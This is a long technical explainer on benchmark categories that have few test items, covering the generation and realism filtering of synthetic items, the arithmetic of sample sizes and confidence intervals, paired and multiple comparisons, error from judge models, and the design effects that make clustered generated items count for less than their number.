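# Synthetic test items for rare benchmark categories: generation, realism filtering and sample size

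## Why rare categories run short of test items

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems, made up of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon of interest. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

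An item is one question or task in a benchmark, along with whatever a grader needs to score the answer. Most builders sort their items into named categories, each measuring one capability or risk, and score each category separately. Reviewers working with Bean and colleagues found separate scores for subsets of items in 363 of the 454 cases they coded (80%), counting splits by difficulty as well as by topic. One reason to split is that an overall label can hide a gap. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) point out that a "poetry" benchmark may never test haikus.

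A category's test items are a sample from its target population, the much larger set of real queries that the score should describe. In a rare category, real usage and existing datasets supply too few items for a reliable score, so builders turn to language models. A synthetic item is one that a language model wrote, wholly or in part, and the generator is the model together with its prompts. Generators also produce unanswerable, repetitive and odd-sounding items, so builders use filters, which discard candidates that fail a given test. One common test is for realism, or how closely an item resembles what real users would send in that category.

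TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations, has, for example, a tip-of-the-tongue track for searches by people who can describe something but can't remember its name. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (2026), the organisers picked 50 subject domains at random, drew six Wikipedia pages from each, and had language models write a query from a summary of each page. This produced 300 queries, six per domain, regardless of how popular the domain is among real searchers.

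### The arithmetic of the long tail

Suppose a company's staff sort a log of 20,000 user queries to its office assistant into 40 categories. Queries in real logs are spread very unevenly across categories. In this log, only 20 queries (0.1%) ask the assistant to reconcile two conflicting spreadsheets, such as a sales ledger and a stock count with different totals for the same product, whereas an even split would put 500 in each category. If the assistant handles 12 of the 20 correctly, it scores 60%, but each query changes the score by five percentage points, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%.

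To get *n* items from a category that makes up a share *p* of traffic, the company needs about *n*/*p* queries. For 100 spreadsheet items, that is 100/0.001 = 100,000 queries, five times the current log. A log of that size would contain 100 such items on average, but nearly half the time it would contain fewer. To be 95% sure of getting at least 100, the company needs about 118,000 queries.

Someone also has to find the spreadsheet conflicts in the log of 20,000 queries. A classifier that catches every conflict but wrongly flags 1% of the other queries would flag about 220, of which about 200 would be false alarms.

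Usage records from the large chatbots have this lopsided shape. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that three broad topics (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) account for nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. In the January edition of its Economic Index, a series on Claude usage, Anthropic (2026) used finer categories and counted over 3,000 distinct work tasks. The ten most common made up 24% of the sampled conversations, and one of them, modifying software to correct errors, made up 6%. The other roughly 2,990 tasks made up the remaining 76%, an average of about 0.025% each. A task with that share would appear about five times in a log of 20,000 queries, and collecting a hundred items for it would require about 400,000 queries. Most of these tasks are probably rarer still, since the more common ones, such as the eleventh and twelfth, raise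 the average.

Nearly any log will have rare categories if the benchmark builder divides it finely enough, so some of the shortage comes from the choice of categories.

### Thin categories in published benchmarks

Well-known benchmarks also have few items in some categories. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on error bars for small tests, collects several examples. FrontierMath, which over 60 expert mathematicians helped to write, has around 300 problems in 23 categories. The average is 13 per category, but some have fewer than three, and a model that tries two problems once each can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. CUAD, a test of contract reading, has 510 documents across 25 contract types, or about 20 per type. LiveBench averages 55 items per task. Bowyer and colleagues argue that a large total doesn't solve the problem, because items from different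 sub-tasks do not behave like draws from one common pool, so each sub-task needs its own error estimate.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real bug reports, each with an estimate of how long an experienced engineer would need. Only three tasks are estimated to take more than four hours, as Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* The category is this small even though the builders included as many tasks above one hour as they could before filling the rest of the set at random, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

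The shortage arose during quality control. Developers checked 1,699 candidate tasks, of which 22.2%, or about 377, appeared to need more than an hour's work. Only 45 of those passed, roughly one in eight, compared with about one in three of all candidates. Brand and Denain suggest this is partly because the screening also removes loosely scoped issues that an engineer with more context might have solved. The shortage then limited what anyone could learn from the set. When OpenAI tested whether removing broken tasks raised scores at each level of difficulty, it found the effect clearest in the two easiest levels, where it had the most tasks.

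Pooling several datasets does not always yield enough items either. For *SORRY-Bench*, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted ten earlier datasets into 44 categories of risk. After they filtered for quality and removed duplicates, many categories still had too few items for a balanced set, so they wrote new ones until each category had ten.

### The options and their costs

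A builder can merge thin categories, as OpenAI did when it offered the 45 tasks above one hour as a single "hard" subset. Merging needs no new test items, but it can hide failures in the rare category. If the company folds its 20 spreadsheet conflicts into a general spreadsheet category of 600 queries, the assistant could fail all 20 and the merged score would drop by at most 3.3 points. Xie and colleagues also object to coarse safety categories because fine ones let a company that is content for its model to give legal advice set that score aside and look at the rest.

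Another option is to drop the category. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) excludes topics with too few conversations from its analysis of conversation length to avoid unstable estimates. That is sound practice for describing usage, but dropping a category from a test can hide the assistant's failures there. Even rare failures can matter, since one wrongly reconciled ledger may do more damage than a hundred clumsy emails.

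Waiting for 80,000 more queries would keep every item real. If 20,000 queries are a month's traffic, the wait is four months, and the mix of queries will change in that time. In the March edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that tax requests were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A company could collect a seasonal category at its peak, but a sample of tax requests collected then would describe people who file at the last minute.

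Experts can write the missing items, but their work is expensive. Bowyer and colleagues give an estimated cost of $2 million for CUAD, or about $3,900 a document. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional work, practitioners built at least 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations. Each task takes an expert seven hours on average to complete and went through about five human reviews. Even so, the benchmark's public portion has only five tasks per occupation.

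Spreadsheet conflicts would take much less work to write than GDPval tasks. But items that experts write to order also differ from real traffic. GDPval prompts supply the full context of the task, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real life it often takes effort to work out the context.

That leaves generation, which could turn the company's 20 spreadsheet items into 500 at little cost. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), which compares generated questions with university students' own, describes the generated ones as "essentially free", while the supply of real ones depends on how many students respond. The practice was already common in the literature up to 2024 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, where 31.2% of the benchmarks took items from language models and 47.5% used synthetic examples to increase their size.

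### Two uses of a category score

Whether 500 generated items would help depends on what the company wants to know. If it wants to estimate how well the assistant serves its users as a whole, the test items should match the mix of queries in the log, with spreadsheet conflicts making up 0.1%. Suppose the assistant succeeds on 90% of queries in the other 39 categories and on 30% of spreadsheet conflicts. Its overall score, weighted by traffic, is then 0.999 × 90 + 0.001 × 30 = 89.94%. The weakness on spreadsheet conflicts lowers the score by only 0.06 percentage points, which is appropriate for this purpose because they account for one query in a thousand.

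The company may instead want to check each capability separately, which requires enough items in every category regardless of demand. GDPval, SORRY-Bench and the TREC queries all follow this plan. With 100 items in each of the 40 categories, the weakness shows up as a score of 30%. However, the simple average over the 4,000 items, now 88.5%, doesn't reflect real traffic, because it gives spreadsheet conflicts 25 times their actual share. Reweighting the category scores by traffic corrects the average, but the weights have to come from the log, not from generated items. According to hamel.dev's guide for developers, *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, synthetic data is suited to testing a known failure that appears rarely in real data, but it doesn't show how common that failure is in production.

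The same choice comes up within the category. Perhaps 15 of the 20 logged queries are vague complaints about totals that do not match, and the rest involve duplicate rows or mixed currencies. A generated set with equal numbers of each kind of conflict checks coverage well, but its average score does not estimate how the people who send these queries fare.

### Random error against systematic error

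A score from 20 real queries carries random error, so another 20 from the same users would have given a different score. If the true success rate is 60%, the typical size of this error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. With 500 independent items, it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2 points. Generating items makes that reduction practical, but it may add systematic error, which does not shrink as the company adds more items. This systematic error, called synthetic bias, is a model's expected score on synthetic items minus its expected score on real items of the same category.

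The two errors combine as total error² = random error² + bias². If the assistant scores 5 points too high on generated spreadsheet conflicts, 500 of them give a typical error of about 5.5 points, half that of the 20 real queries. If it scores 15 points too high, the typical error is about 15 points, and the company would do better to use its 20 real queries. The two sets are equally accurate when the bias is just under 11 points.

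There is reason to expect some bias in generated test items. In a study of shopping search, *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026), 118,098 generated queries averaged 17.6 words, while 15,304 queries from the live site averaged 4.8. A longer query may be easier because it spells out more, or harder because it sets more conditions, so length alone does not show how difficulty changes. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, trimming the generated set to the size of the real one left the two sets as different as before. Gill and colleagues (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, call for a critical reassessment of building benchmarks from generated items.

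The company cannot measure the bias accurately enough to subtract it, because a comparison of its 20 real queries with 500 generated ones would have a typical error of about 11 points. A bias of 10 points would cancel nearly all the benefit of generating queries, and it could easily go unnoticed.

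## Statistical theory: how many items a category score needs

The errors of 11 points for 20 items and 2 points for 500 are standard errors, the typical distance between a score and the true success rate. The formula for them treats the items as a random sample from the target population. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which brought much of this statistical theory to language-model testing, makes the same assumption.

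### From one item to a standard error

Suppose the assistant handles a share *p* of all its users' spreadsheet conflicts correctly. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the average score is *p*. The squared distance from that average is (1 − *p*)² for a correct answer and *p*² for a wrong one. Weighting each by its probability gives *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single item's score.

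Variances of independent items add, so the number of correct answers out of *n* has variance *n* × *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing that number by *n* to get a score divides the variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error of a category score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. At a true success rate of 80%, the standard error is 12.6 points with 10 items, 4.0 with 100 and 2.3 with 300, so the last 200 items remove only 1.7 points. For a given number of items, the error is largest when the true success rate is 50%, and at 80% it is a fifth smaller.

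Some of the error comes from the assistant rather than the choice of items, since a language model may solve a conflict on one attempt and fail it on the next. With only 20 real conflicts, the company can run each one several times and average the results. In Miller's example, where item difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial, averaging *K* answers per item multiplies the variance by (1 + 2/*K*)/3. Five answers each would then make the 20 conflicts as informative as about 43 conflicts with one answer each. More reruns could not raise that figure above 60, because the remaining error comes from having only 20 conflicts. Treating the 100 answers as 100 separate items would overstate the precision.

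### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed score, which also replaces the unknown *p* when calculating the standard error. The method's interval coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true rate over repeated samples. If the method works, this share is 95%.

With few items, this formula can give absurd results. For 8 correct out of 10, it gives an interval of 55% to 105%. For 10 out of 10, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, even though an assistant with a true success rate of 80% would get all ten right about 11% of the time. For 0 out of 10, the interval likewise shrinks to 0%.

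The Wilson interval, from a 1927 paper by the statistician Edwin Wilson, avoids this by not plugging the observed score into the standard error. It takes each possible true rate, works out the standard error at that rate, and keeps the rate if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the two ends of the interval, where *s* is the observed score and *z* is 1.96:

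(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a score of 8 out of 10, the centre is (0.8 + 0.192)/1.384, or about 72%, and the interval extends about 23 percentage points each way, from 49% to 94%. The extra terms move the centre towards 50%, and their effect shrinks as *n* grows.

A Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same result. It treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then updates on the results. After *c* correct and *w* wrong answers, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(1 + *c*, 1 + *w*), and its middle 95% is the interval.

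| Correct answers | Usual formula | Wilson interval | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 55–105% | 49–94% | 48–94% |
| 80 of 100 | 72–88% | 71–87% | 71–87% |
| 240 of 300 | 75–85% | 75–84% | 75–84% |

The posterior also gives the probability that the true success rate is below a given value, which a confidence interval does not. For the company's 12 correct out of 20, the posterior is Beta(13, 9), so the probability that the true success rate is below 50% is 19%.

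Category scores in published work have errors of the size these formulas predict. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) has intervals of about ±6 to 8 points for categories with 159 and 183 items. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), with 767 to 1,074 items per category, has intervals of about ±3 points.

### How often the usual formula fails

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated benchmarks, where they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), 80,000 in all. They then counted how many intervals contained the true accuracy.

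Intervals from the usual formula contained the true accuracy less often than their nominal rate, and the gap was largest in the smallest datasets. Even at 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the same items thousands of times, also had less than nominal coverage. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage at small sizes. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

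The interval's collapse to zero width at 0% and 100% explains much of the coverage shortfall at 100 items. When all true accuracies are equally likely, so are all counts of correct answers from 0 to 100. Two of those 101 counts give a zero-width interval, which always misses the true accuracy, and these misses account for nearly 2 of the 2.5 missing percentage points. The usual formula is least safe for strong models on easy categories. At 100 items, its exact coverage is about 94% for a model with a true accuracy of 50%, but only about 88% for one at 95%.

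The Beta interval also has a weakness, because its starting assumption may be wrong. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from narrower ranges, the Beta intervals were too wide in small datasets, though the problem faded quickly as the datasets grew.

Miller recommends the usual formula for tests with many questions, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. It is hard to decide how many is enough, and Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't name a threshold. The Wilson interval takes one line of code and does no worse in large samples, so someone building a test with rare categories has little reason to use anything simpler.

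### What zero failures permits

Some failures should almost never happen, such as an assistant overwriting the only copy of a ledger. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* independent items without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound *U* is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *U*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

*U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 10 items without a failure, the bound is about 26%. It falls to 14% after 20 items, 3% after 100 and 1% after 300. For large *n* it is close to 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate the risk of a complication they have not yet seen. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the discussion to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does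 not show that the risk is zero.

A company needs 299 test items with no failures to claim a failure rate below 1%, or 473 if one item fails. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 items with no failures, according to *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the formula to false alarms in detecting AI-written text. The paper adds that the tester must fix the number of items before seeing any results, and that the items must be independent, which shared authorship or related prompts can prevent. Both conditions are easy to break with generated items, because new ones are easy to add and many come from the same prompt.

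Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result, one with no failures, should change anyone's mind. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if a model's failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps distinguish those two rates.

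Kaur argues that for very rare failures, improving the items helps a tester more than adding items. In an invented example, a procedure makes an unsafe model fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One trial without a failure then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 failure-free items from an ordinary test meant to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A generator could write such provocative items on request. They would help distinguish a sound assistant from a faulty one, but their failure rate would not estimate the rate among the company's real users.

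### Comparing two models

The company may care more about which of two models to use than about the exact score. Suppose one model handles 80% of spreadsheet conflicts and the other 70%, and each answers its own set of *n* items. The variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the scores' variances, (0.16 + 0.21)/*n*, or 0.37/*n*.

A conventional test declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so that two equally good models set it off only 5% of the time. The test's power is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For 80% power, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off, or 2.80 in all. The requirement is then:

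*n* = 2.80² × 0.37 / 0.10² ≈ 290 items for each model

With 100 items each, the power is 38%, so the company would usually miss a 10-point gap. To detect a 5-point gap, between 80% and 75%, it needs nearly 1,100 items each.

Giving both models the same items can greatly reduce the number of items needed, and is one of Miller's main recommendations for language models. Neither model can then score higher because its items happened to be easier, and the gap depends only on items that just one model gets right. Suppose the better model alone is right on 15% of items and the weaker one alone on 5%. The gap is still 10 points, but the variance per item falls to 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10² = 0.19, and the requirement drops to about 150 items. If the two models' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on 38% of items, and using the same items would not reduce the variance.

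Models tend to do badly on the same items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the paired gap is about equal to the variance of one model's score. A paired test therefore needs roughly half as many items as an unpaired one, in line with the example above. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired test can detect a gap of 11 points between two models scoring near 50%, while a paired test can detect a gap of 8 points. If the tester also averages many answers to each problem, a gap of 2 to 4 points is enough.

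Pairing saves more items when the models are nearly identical. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) looked at 1,707 comparisons between language models and their compressed versions. Pairing cut the number of items needed by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7, depending on the benchmark.

Those item counts are for a different task, which is to show that two models are equally good. Failing to find a gap does not show this, since a small enough test will never find one. *BudgetBench* (2026), a protocol for comparing memory strategies in AI agents, warns that an interval containing zero establishes neither equality nor equivalence. To show equivalence, the tester has to choose in advance the largest gap that would be acceptable, called the margin, and then show that the true gap is smaller. With 80% power and no true difference, Singh's formula gives:

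*n* = 2.49² × *d* / margin²

Here *d* is the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the company wants to switch to a cheaper model, and *d* is 20% for spreadsheet conflicts. The company needs about 500 items to show that the two models are within 5 points of each other, and about 3,100 to show that they are within 2.

A small gap between two models' scores may not be enough to show that they are equivalent. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 school math problems. The versions scored only 0.58 points apart, but their results differed on 17.7% of the problems, so showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems.

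### Forty categories at once

The more categories a benchmark has, the more likely it is that at least one will score low by chance. Suppose a benchmark has 40 categories with 20 independent items each, and the assistant's true success rate is 80% in every category. The probability that at least one category scores 60% or lower is about 73%. If the staff noticed the spreadsheet conflicts category only because its score was low, the company's 60% there could therefore be due to chance alone.

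Significance tests have the same problem. Suppose the company tests a new version of the assistant against the old one in all 40 categories, and nothing has changed. At the 5% level, it should expect two false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below. It uses each test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two versions were equally good. The tester sorts the 40 p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/40 = 0.00125, the next with 0.05/39, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If the three smallest are 0.0004, 0.001 and 0.003, the first two pass and the third fails because it exceeds 0.05/38 = 0.0013, so the company reports changes in two categories.

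The correction makes real changes harder to detect. To pass the strictest threshold, a gap has to exceed 3.23 standard errors instead of 1.96. For the paired comparison of models at 80% and 70%, this raises the number of items needed per category from about 150 to about 315, or 12,600 across the benchmark. A tester who can accept some false alarms may prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes. A company that decides before the test that it cares only about spreadsheet conflicts needs no correction for that one comparison.

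Correcting for multiple comparisons can make differences between models non-significant even on a very large benchmark. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for statistical tests, reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, each between 0.8 and 1.3 points, were significant before Holm's correction but not after it. Only overall scores were public, so Chandrahas used an unpaired test. A paired test might have found some of these gaps significant even after correction.

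### Error from a single judge model

The calculations so far assume that every answer is marked correctly. That is realistic when a spreadsheet conflict has one correct total. But the assistant may also have to explain why a ledger and a stock count differ, and builders often use a judge model (a language model that rates other models' answers) to grade such explanations.

Judge models differ in which systems they rate highly. For example, one judge may give higher marks to long answers, which favors assistants that write them. Adding more items will not remove this bias, because the judge applies it to every item.

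Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, puts this in a formula. With *I* items, *J* judges and *R* repeated ratings, the error variance in comparing systems is:

*a*/*I* + *b*/*J* + *c*/(*I* × *J*) + *d*/(*I* × *J* × *R*)

The *a* term arises because systems do relatively better on some items than on others, and the *b* term because they do relatively better with some judges than with others. The *c* term covers particular combinations of item and judge, and *d* is the leftover variation between repeated ratings. With one judge and unlimited items, only the *b* term remains.

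Suppose the company compares two assistants on 150 shared items. The items contribute a standard error of 3.6 points, and the company's only judge adds a typical error of 3 points. The combined error is √(3.6² + 3²), or about 4.7 points. With 1,500 items, the error from the items falls to 1.1 points, but the combined error is still 3.2.

Anand also expresses the limit as a reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between systems. If *S* is the variance of those real differences, the reliability with one judge cannot exceed *S*/(*S* + *b*). To measure this ceiling, Anand collected 350,000 judgments from nine judge models, which rated answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) on a scale from 0 to 5. On items from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, the ceiling was 0.60, below the conventional standard of 0.8. Reaching 0.8 with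 30 items would take 25 judges.

Those nine judges included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. With only the six current models, the ceiling rose to 0.798 on MT-Bench, just short of the standard, and to between 0.83 and 0.93 on the other three item sets. One good judge is therefore enough for some item sets but not others, and a builder cannot tell which without trying several judges on the same answers.

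How judges are asked to grade also matters. When Anand used MT-Bench's own instructions, its 1-to-10 scale and its reference answers for math, reasoning and coding, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3 on matched material. Asking judges which of two answers is better, instead of for a score, raised the ceiling to 0.99, although that estimate rests on only 11 systems. In this format, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, a bias that can be balanced out by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. With one judge, increasing the number of items from 30 to 500 reduced the smallest detectable difference in win rate from 19 points to 10.

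Adding judges reduces the error only where the judges disagree. If all of them overrate long answers, averaging their scores doesn't remove the bias. In a further test with five open-weight judges, Anand found that models from different families disagreed about twice as much as models from the same family, so a panel from a single developer may provide fewer independent judgments than it has judges.

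*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that a builder can run before relying on a judge model in place of a human annotator. The test requires at least three human labels per item, and checks whether replacing one of them with the model's label lowers agreement by more than a small margin. In trials with 18 models and 20 datasets, about 100 items were often enough for the test. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 cases.

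### Minimum sizes by purpose

Published rules of thumb differ widely. *BudgetBench* suggests 30 to 50 items for a coarse comparison and at least 100 per family of tasks for a benchmark paper, while Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark. The two minimums are suited to detecting gaps of different sizes. With the disagreement rates used above, 100 shared items are enough to detect a gap of about 12 points. Miller's figure comes from an example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions.

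The table gives the number of items needed per category, assuming the items are independent and representative of real queries. Comparisons have 80% power at the 5% significance level unless noted otherwise.

| Purpose | Minimum items | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the test runs | 1–3 per task | *BudgetBench* |
| See at least one case of a failure that affects 10% of queries | 29 | 95% chance of seeing one |
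| Estimate a success rate to within 10 points | About 60 | Rate near 80%; about 100 if near 50% |
| Check a judge model against human annotators | About 100 | Omar and colleagues; at least three human labels per item |
| Detect a gap between models at 80% and 70% | About 150 shared items, or 290 for each model | Models disagree on 20% of shared items |
| Estimate a success rate to within 5 points | About 250 | Rate near 80%; about 385 if near 50% |
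| Show that a failure rate is below 1% | 299 | No failures, 95% confidence |
| Detect the same 10-point gap while testing 40 categories | About 315 shared items | Strictest threshold in Holm's correction |
| Show that two models are within 5 points of each other | About 500 shared items | Models disagree on 20% of items; no true difference |
| Detect a 3-point gap | About 970 shared items | Miller's example, with partial credit and no variation between answers |
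| Show that a failure rate is below 0.1% | 2,995 | No failures, 95% confidence |

The number of items a category needs depends on the decision the score has to support. With 100 items, a builder can show that an assistant fails about half the time, but not that it fails less than 1% of the time. The number also depends on the success rate, how similar the models are and how many categories are being tested. A builder knows little about the first two before collecting some data.

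In theory, 500 generated spreadsheet conflicts would give the company enough items for every purpose in the table except the last two. But if the items resemble one another, they may provide less information than 500 independent items, and adding more will not correct bias that comes from using synthetic items.

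## Statistical theory: why similar items count for less than their number

Suppose the company asks a generator for 25 variations on each of its 20 real spreadsheet conflicts. This gives 500 items but only 20 seeds, the real queries the generator worked from. If one seed has a ledger in euros and a stock list in dollars, and the assistant never checks currencies, it will probably fail all 25 variations. The first failure reveals the weakness, and the other 24 add little new information.

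Many builders also generate items from shared templates (fixed texts with gaps for names and numbers) or personas (short descriptions of imagined users). Items from one generator may share phrasing as well, such as always naming both files in the first sentence. When a shared feature affects whether the assistant succeeds, the results on the items that share it are correlated.

### The design effect

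To calculate how much less similar items count, we can treat each result as the sum of the overall success rate, a shift shared by every item from the same seed, and a leftover specific to that item. If the shifts have variance *B* and the leftovers have variance *W*, the correlation between two items from the same seed, or intraclass correlation, is ρ = *B*/(*B* + *W*). It is 0 if the seed makes no difference, and 1 if all items from a seed succeed or fail together.

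Now take the average of *n* items, made up of *k* seeds with *m* items each. The *n* leftovers are independent, so they contribute *W*/*n* to the variance of the score. But there are only *k* independent shifts, which contribute *B*/*k*, or *mB*/*n*. Writing σ² for the total variance *B* + *W* gives:

variance of the score = (*W* + *mB*)/*n* = (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance for *n* independent items. The second, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, is the design effect, which measures how much similarity inflates the variance. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective number of items, which is how many independent items would give the same precision. The idea comes from survey research, where interviewers often question several people in the same village. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026),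 the formula still works reasonably well with the average *m* when groups differ in size.

For 100 items from 10 templates with ρ = 0.74, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so the items are worth about 100/7.66 = 13 independent ones. As *m* grows, the effective number approaches *k*/ρ, which is 13.5 here, so adding any number of variants of the same 10 templates would contribute the equivalent of less than one independent item.

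| Items and seeds | ρ = 0.03 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items from 50 seeds | 97 | 91 | 57 |
| 100 items from 10 seeds | 79 | 53 | 13 |
| 500 items from 100 seeds | 446 | 357 | 126 |
| 500 items from 20 seeds | 291 | 147 | 27 |

The last row is the company's set. Kaur uses ρ = 0.1 as an example of modest clustering, but even that reduces the set's effective sample size by about 70%. At ρ = 0.74 and a 60% success rate, the 500 items give a standard error of about 9.5 points, compared with 11 for the company's 20 real queries and the 2 it had hoped for.

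### Measured losses

The value of 0.74 comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), which tests the formula on real evaluation results. One benchmark was GSM-Symbolic, which turns school math questions into templates and fills them with different names and numbers. Qiu used 250 templates based on 100 original questions, with 20 variants of each, and collected 64 answers to every problem from a small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct.

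Qiu then simulated tests of 100 problems, drawing 1,000 tests for each design. The designs had the same mix of difficulty and differed only in the number of templates. The table shows the standard deviation of the score across draws and how often two kinds of nominal 95% interval contained the score on the whole pool.

| Design | Standard deviation | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
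|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in all four designs because its formula uses only the number of problems and the spread of their results. With 10 templates, it missed the true value about half the time.

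The loss was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 code repositories. Across 129 publicly submitted systems, the repository typically accounted for 3.4% of the variance in results. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks were worth about 26 random ones. Tasks from the same repository usually involve different bugs, whereas variants of a template are the same problem with different numbers. Generated items could fall anywhere between these cases, depending on how much they differ from the seed.

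### Predicting the loss with a pilot

A builder can estimate ρ before building a full test. Qiu set aside 15 of the original GSM questions as a pilot, estimated ρ from their templates, and predicted how much the standard deviation would grow on templates from the other 85. For 10 templates, the simple formula predicted a factor of √7.66, or 2.77, but the measured factor was 3.52. The prediction was too low because the 100-template test used a large share of the available templates, which made its repeated draws unusually alike. Allowing for the limited pool raised the prediction to 3.49. These figures are medians over 20 choices of pilot, and single predictions were off by up to 16%.

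The simple factor is still right for widening an ordinary interval, since the ordinary formula also doesn't account for the limited pool. Widening the intervals this way brought coverage on the concentrated designs to 93–98%. It worked less well when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, where coverage with 10 templates reached only 76%.

The SWE-bench pilot needed no new runs because earlier systems' results were public. Results from ten systems were enough to predict the typical loss for the other 119 to within 3%, as long as the test drew on at least two repositories.

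Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. With only six questions, predictions ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high. The pilot and the main test should not share seeds, even through different templates. The GSM pilot took 2,560 model calls and a full test took 1,600, so a pilot is worthwhile only if the builder reuses the estimate over many tests.

The company has just enough seeds for such a pilot, and could run five variations of each. It should test its own assistant, because ρ depends on the model as well as the items, and the GSM results come from one small model. It should also first choose a mix of easy and hard items and keep it constant. When Qiu grouped the problems in another benchmark, MATH-500, by subject and difficulty, the formula again fitted well. But keeping the mix constant removed the excess variance, so the variance came from changes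 in the mix, not from shared sources.

### Comparing models on clustered items

Clustering can also make two models look easier to tell apart than they are. For *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert-written rules. One part of the benchmark has 5,180 questions, about 44 per rule. The paper reports an intraclass correlation of 0.896 and an effective sample size of about 130.

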